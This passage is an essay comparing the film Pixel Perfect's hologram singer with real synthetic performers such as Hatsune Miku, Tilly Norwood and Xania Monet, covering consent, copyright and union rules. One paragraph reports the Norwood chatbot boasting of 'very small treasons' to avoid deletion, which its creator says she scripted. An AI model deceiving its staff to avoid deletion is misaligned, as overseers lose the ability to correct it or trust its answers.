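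The crowd applauds when Loretta's image breaks up at the second concert, though it has some reason to feel cheated, and the film never suggests that the crowd is wrong. But the applause makes things worse for Sam. Until that night Loretta had to pass for a human singer, and Sam could at least hope to learn to dance. Afterwards people come to see a hologram, and Sam can't match that by practising.

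Harshtone and Skygraph's plan for more holographic stars would "rob them all of their individuality", according to the Disney+ listing. The executives' motive is obvious, because Loretta has already walked out on Roscoe once and could do so again, which makes her a risky investment.

With Loretta gone, Sam tries to perform Loretta's act and ends up in a coma. Loretta never ran that risk, because she is a hologram and can't be physically injured.

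The film criticizes people who take away a performer's choice, not artificial singers themselves. The crowd doesn't boo Loretta, and she returns to join the human performers in the closing concert. Fibbs offers Loretta the choice he gave up as a singer. Sam also has little choice, because Roscoe doesn't tell her what he is entering in the tryouts.

Sam gets her job back because lightning removes her rival, and the film never shows how a human singer and a holographic one might share a band.

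### What Loretta takes from others

Nothing in the story suggests that Roscoe asked or paid the singers whose features he gave Loretta. The film treats what he took from Sam as a problem, mainly because of the crosses on her photographs, but doesn't treat what he took from the professionals that way. In September 2003, four months before the premiere, American record companies began suing people who shared songs online, yet nobody at Harshtone seems to wonder where Roscoe got his material.

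Loretta's borrowing becomes a problem only when she tries to write for the band. According to The Verge Today, all she can do is steal bits of famous songs. The scene is more likely about her having nothing of her own to sing about than about theft. She spends much of the film looking for experiences, and at the closing concert Sam is the one with something to sing about, namely Loretta.

The failed song is also the most dated part of the film. Loretta's borrowing is obvious because the pieces she uses are famous. Listeners often can't identify the sources of a song from a current music generator, so much of the argument is now about the recordings used in training rather than the finished song. Reuters' *New awards show celebrates AI music and its creators* (2026) reports that record labels have sued AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI for training models on copyrighted works. The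 companies say the "fair use" doctrine in American law protects them.

### Hatsune Miku and the projected dead

The Japanese star Hatsune Miku, whom Bergado describes as "just like Loretta", resembles her mostly superficially. Miku is a synthetic voice that Crypton Future Media began selling in 2007, with a drawing of a girl with long turquoise pigtails on the box. A user enters a tune and words, and the software sings them. At concerts a projected Miku performs with a live human band, much as Loretta fronts the Zettabytes, but people have prepared every note and step of Miku's performance.

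Miku doesn't have Loretta's trouble with songwriting, because fans have written tens of thousands of songs for the voice and decide what it sings. The software builds the voice from samples that the actress Saki Fujita agreed to record. Crypton controls the commercial use of the character and earns money from both the character and the software, while songwriters can earn money from their songs. Nobody claims that Miku wants anything. Singers probably lose little work to Miku, since many of the amateurs who write for the voice could never have hired a singer.

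Tupac Shakur seemed to perform at the Coachella festival in 2012, more than fifteen years after his death. An effects company had prepared images of him in advance, and a projector reflected them off a sheet of transparent film while the rappers Dr. Dre and Snoop Dogg performed live on the same stage. The figure greeted Coachella by name, but Shakur died in 1996 and the festival began in 1999, so someone else supplied the greeting.

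The Verge Today lists similar appearances by Ol' Dirty Bastard in 2013 and Michael Jackson in 2014. Each of these shows uses one dead performer's voice, face and songs, so it is fairly clear that the producers need permission from that performer's heirs. Bergado describes a planned duet between Christina Aguilera and a projection of Whitney Houston on the television contest *The Voice*. Ariana Grande took the slot instead, reportedly because the image didn't meet the Houston family's standards.

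The promoters and effects companies get the money, and the estate gets a share if the heirs negotiated one. Nobody thinks the projection wants anything, though people may argue about what the dead singer would have wanted.

### Tilly Norwood and the actors' union

Software can now generate a performer who isn't a copy of any one star. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen actors, had a name for this before the best-known example appeared. Its *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024) defines a "synthetic performer" as a wholly synthetic character with no basis in an actual performer. The union calls a character created to resemble a real actor a "digital replica", and other terms apply. The Coachella Shakur was a replica in this sense. Loretta fits neither category well, because Roscoe copied real people but took only a little from each.

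Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", raises the same difficulty. Particle6, a London company founded by the Dutch actress and producer Eline van der Velden, introduced the character in July 2025. Two months later, news that talent agencies were interested caused a row. Mara Wilson, who starred in *Matilda* as a child, asked about the "hundreds of living young women whose faces were composited together" to make Norwood. The newspaper Dawn also quotes her next question: "You couldn't hire any of them?" Roscoe would have found that hard to answer, because he already had Sam to sing.

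SAG-AFTRA (2025) said that Norwood "is not an actor" but a character made by a program trained on the work of countless professional performers without permission or payment. The union also said that the character had no life experience or emotion, and that audiences weren't interested in such characters. Bloomberg's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025) quotes another of the union's charges, "using stolen performances to put actors out of work".

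These objections partly conflict. If audiences don't want to watch Norwood, actors have little to fear from it, though the crowd in *Pixel Perfect* needs only a moment's silence to get used to Loretta. Norwood's lack of emotion also matters less than it seems to. In the film, Loretta has feelings, and she still takes Sam's place using features that Roscoe copied without asking. The union's complaints about consent, payment and jobs would still apply if Norwood had feelings too.

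Van der Velden replied that Norwood was "not a replacement for a human being, but a creative work", according to the trade magazine Broadcast. By 2026 Particle6 was calling the character an "awareness project" on her website, *Tilly Norwood*, and asking for rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure. The company can make money from both supporters and critics, because the site sells a Tilly mug and an anti-Tilly mug for £22.50 each.

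Her earlier statements make the reply harder to accept. Shortly before the union's statement, she predicted that the next cultural icons would be synthetic, "stars who never tire, never age, and can interact with their fans". Comics Beat's *SAG-AFTRA firmly states AI can't replace human performers* adds that her talent studio, Xicoia, wanted to develop more than 40 digital personalities. That is very close to what Harshtone and Skygraph had in mind. She also spoke of making Norwood the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman. ABC News' *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026) reports that when an interviewer raised this in December 2025, she said it was "absolutely not my plan".

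The little evidence so far supports her on jobs. In CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*, from July 2026, she points out that her small team has grown sixfold, partly by hiring actors. Reuters' *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026) noted the same month that nobody had cast Norwood in a film since the launch. The first role, in the feature *Misaligned*, came from Particle6 itself. But the union is worried about what studios will do once such characters are good enough, and one company's growth can't show that.

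The charge of stolen work is harder to answer. An interviewer for the Hollywood newsletter The Ankler wrote that van der Velden works only with licensed material. However, *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies* (Edwards, 2026) describes Norwood as a 15-page prompt that works equally well on any major language model. Van der Velden can license the material she supplies, but she doesn't control what other companies used to train those models.

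The union has turned part of its objection into contract terms. In June 2026 its members ratified a four-year agreement with the major studios, with 91.4 per cent in favour on a turnout of 19.3 per cent. The agreement lets producers use an AI performer only if the performer brings "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital avatar, according to the news report *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. The union argues that this wording, together with arbitration, will limit AI performers to a handful of unusual cases. Loretta might well be one of them, since she can defy gravity. The test considers what an AI performer adds to a production, but not whether the performer agreed to take part, which is what Fibbs cares about.

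*Misaligned*, which was in early development when Particle6 announced it, sounds much like *Pixel Perfect*. In the synopsis quoted by ABC News, Tilly is an AI with no real body, no childhood and no experience of her own, "only access to everyone else's". A rogue bot persuades her to abandon her guardrails and develop desires. As she becomes more human, she grows more famous and also ashamed that her existence depends on the whole of humanity. Loretta never seems to feel that shame, even when her song turns out to be other people's.

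The Norwood chatbot didn't express the shame that Norwood shows in the script. Edwards interviewed it in Lisbon in November 2026 and asked whether it felt guilty about possibly taking jobs. It called guilt "a very human feeling" for which it might not have the hardware. Asked about avoiding deletion, it boasted about "very small treasons", meaning unapproved answers that the staff took for a bug. If Loretta said this, it would be the start of a rebellion. Van der Velden told Edwards that she had written the fondness for small lies into the prompt as part of the character, and that Norwood had not developed it on its own. Edwards states that Norwood isn't aware of anything.

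### A record deal without an audition

Like Loretta, an artificial singer already has a public career and a record contract. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics for the R&B singer Xania Monet and generates the music and voice with a program called Suno. Billboard called Monet the first known AI artist to reach one of its radio charts. In September 2025, Hallwood Media signed the project in a deal worth up to $3 million, according to *Xania Monet Monet Monet* (Ranade, 2025).

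Jones got her contract even though she neither appeared on screen nor sang during a video call with record executives, according to Black Enterprise's *AI-Generated Artist, Xania Monet, Signs $3M Recording Deal*. In the film, by contrast, Sam could sing but failed her audition because of how she moved.

Real listeners and broadcasters have been more divided than the crowd in the film. At the first AI Music Awards, in Los Angeles on 13 November 2026, Monet won artist of the year and Jones's work won the song and album prizes, but the voters were themselves AI artists. *Xania Monet Wins Four at the First AI Music Awards* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes Monet's manager, Romel Murphy, complaining that the radio company iHeartRadio had pulled the singer from its stations for being AI.

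In the film, the Zettabytes have a human singer and add an artificial one who can dance. At the ceremony in Los Angeles, many of the acts instead had artificial singers and put human performers on stage with them. Lawrence thought the dancers were the high point of the spectacle.

Jones has something in common with Sam. Many of the nominees told Reuters that they had stories to tell but lacked some of the skills to set them to music, and Sam lacked one skill that the business wanted. But Jones chose the technology herself, while Roscoe chose it for Sam, and what he built took over the singing, which Sam could already do. Murphy estimates that about 90 per cent of Jones's lyrics draw on personal experience, according to The Decoder's *AI artist Xania Monet signs $3 million record deal with Hallwood Media*. Jones also stands to be paid.

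Jones's success may hurt other people. Musicians told Reuters that AI songs take work from singers, producers, engineers and songwriters. *AI Artists in the Music Industry*, a New York University law journal article, reports that the singer Kehlani objected that AI can produce a whole song without crediting anyone. According to The Decoder, subsidiaries of several large labels did not bid for Monet because their parent companies were suing Suno over copyright. It is also unclear how much of a Monet song Jones can own. American copyright law protects her lyrics because a human wrote them, but Suno generates the melody and the vocal performance.

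No one involved claims that Monet has wishes. The awards show's organisers and guests wanted the audience to think about the people instead, and one presenter insisted that "the human behind it is real". But the show overran, and closing music drowned out most of Jones's acceptance speech for best song.

### Whose agreement counts

Loretta can refuse her employer, as she does with both Roscoe and Harshtone. But Jones can release a song without Monet's consent, and a promoter can stage a projection of a dead performer with the heirs' permission.

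The Norwood chatbot's statement to Edwards that it would "refuse roles that replace real actors" is better understood as Particle6's policy in the first person than as evidence that Norwood is an exception. Edwards gives no example of Norwood turning down a part that van der Velden wanted it to play, and van der Velden could presumably change the chatbot's answer by editing the prompt.

Harshtone's plan assumes that a company can likewise build a hologram that never argues. The plan horrifies Roscoe because he knows Loretta, who has a will and would lose it. But if Harshtone had built a new star without a will, it would be hard to say whom the company had taken one from, and Fibbs would have had nobody to offer a choice. Norwood and Monet appear to be performers of this kind, so the film's complaint on behalf of holograms gives no reason to object to them.

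The film's complaint on behalf of people still holds, because every artificial performer depends on somebody's performances. Fujita agreed to lend her voice to Miku, and Houston's family was able to stop a projection. Most of the singers and actors whose work was used to train today's AI models probably had no chance to agree or refuse, and neither did Michelle Branch when Roscoe went through his CDs.
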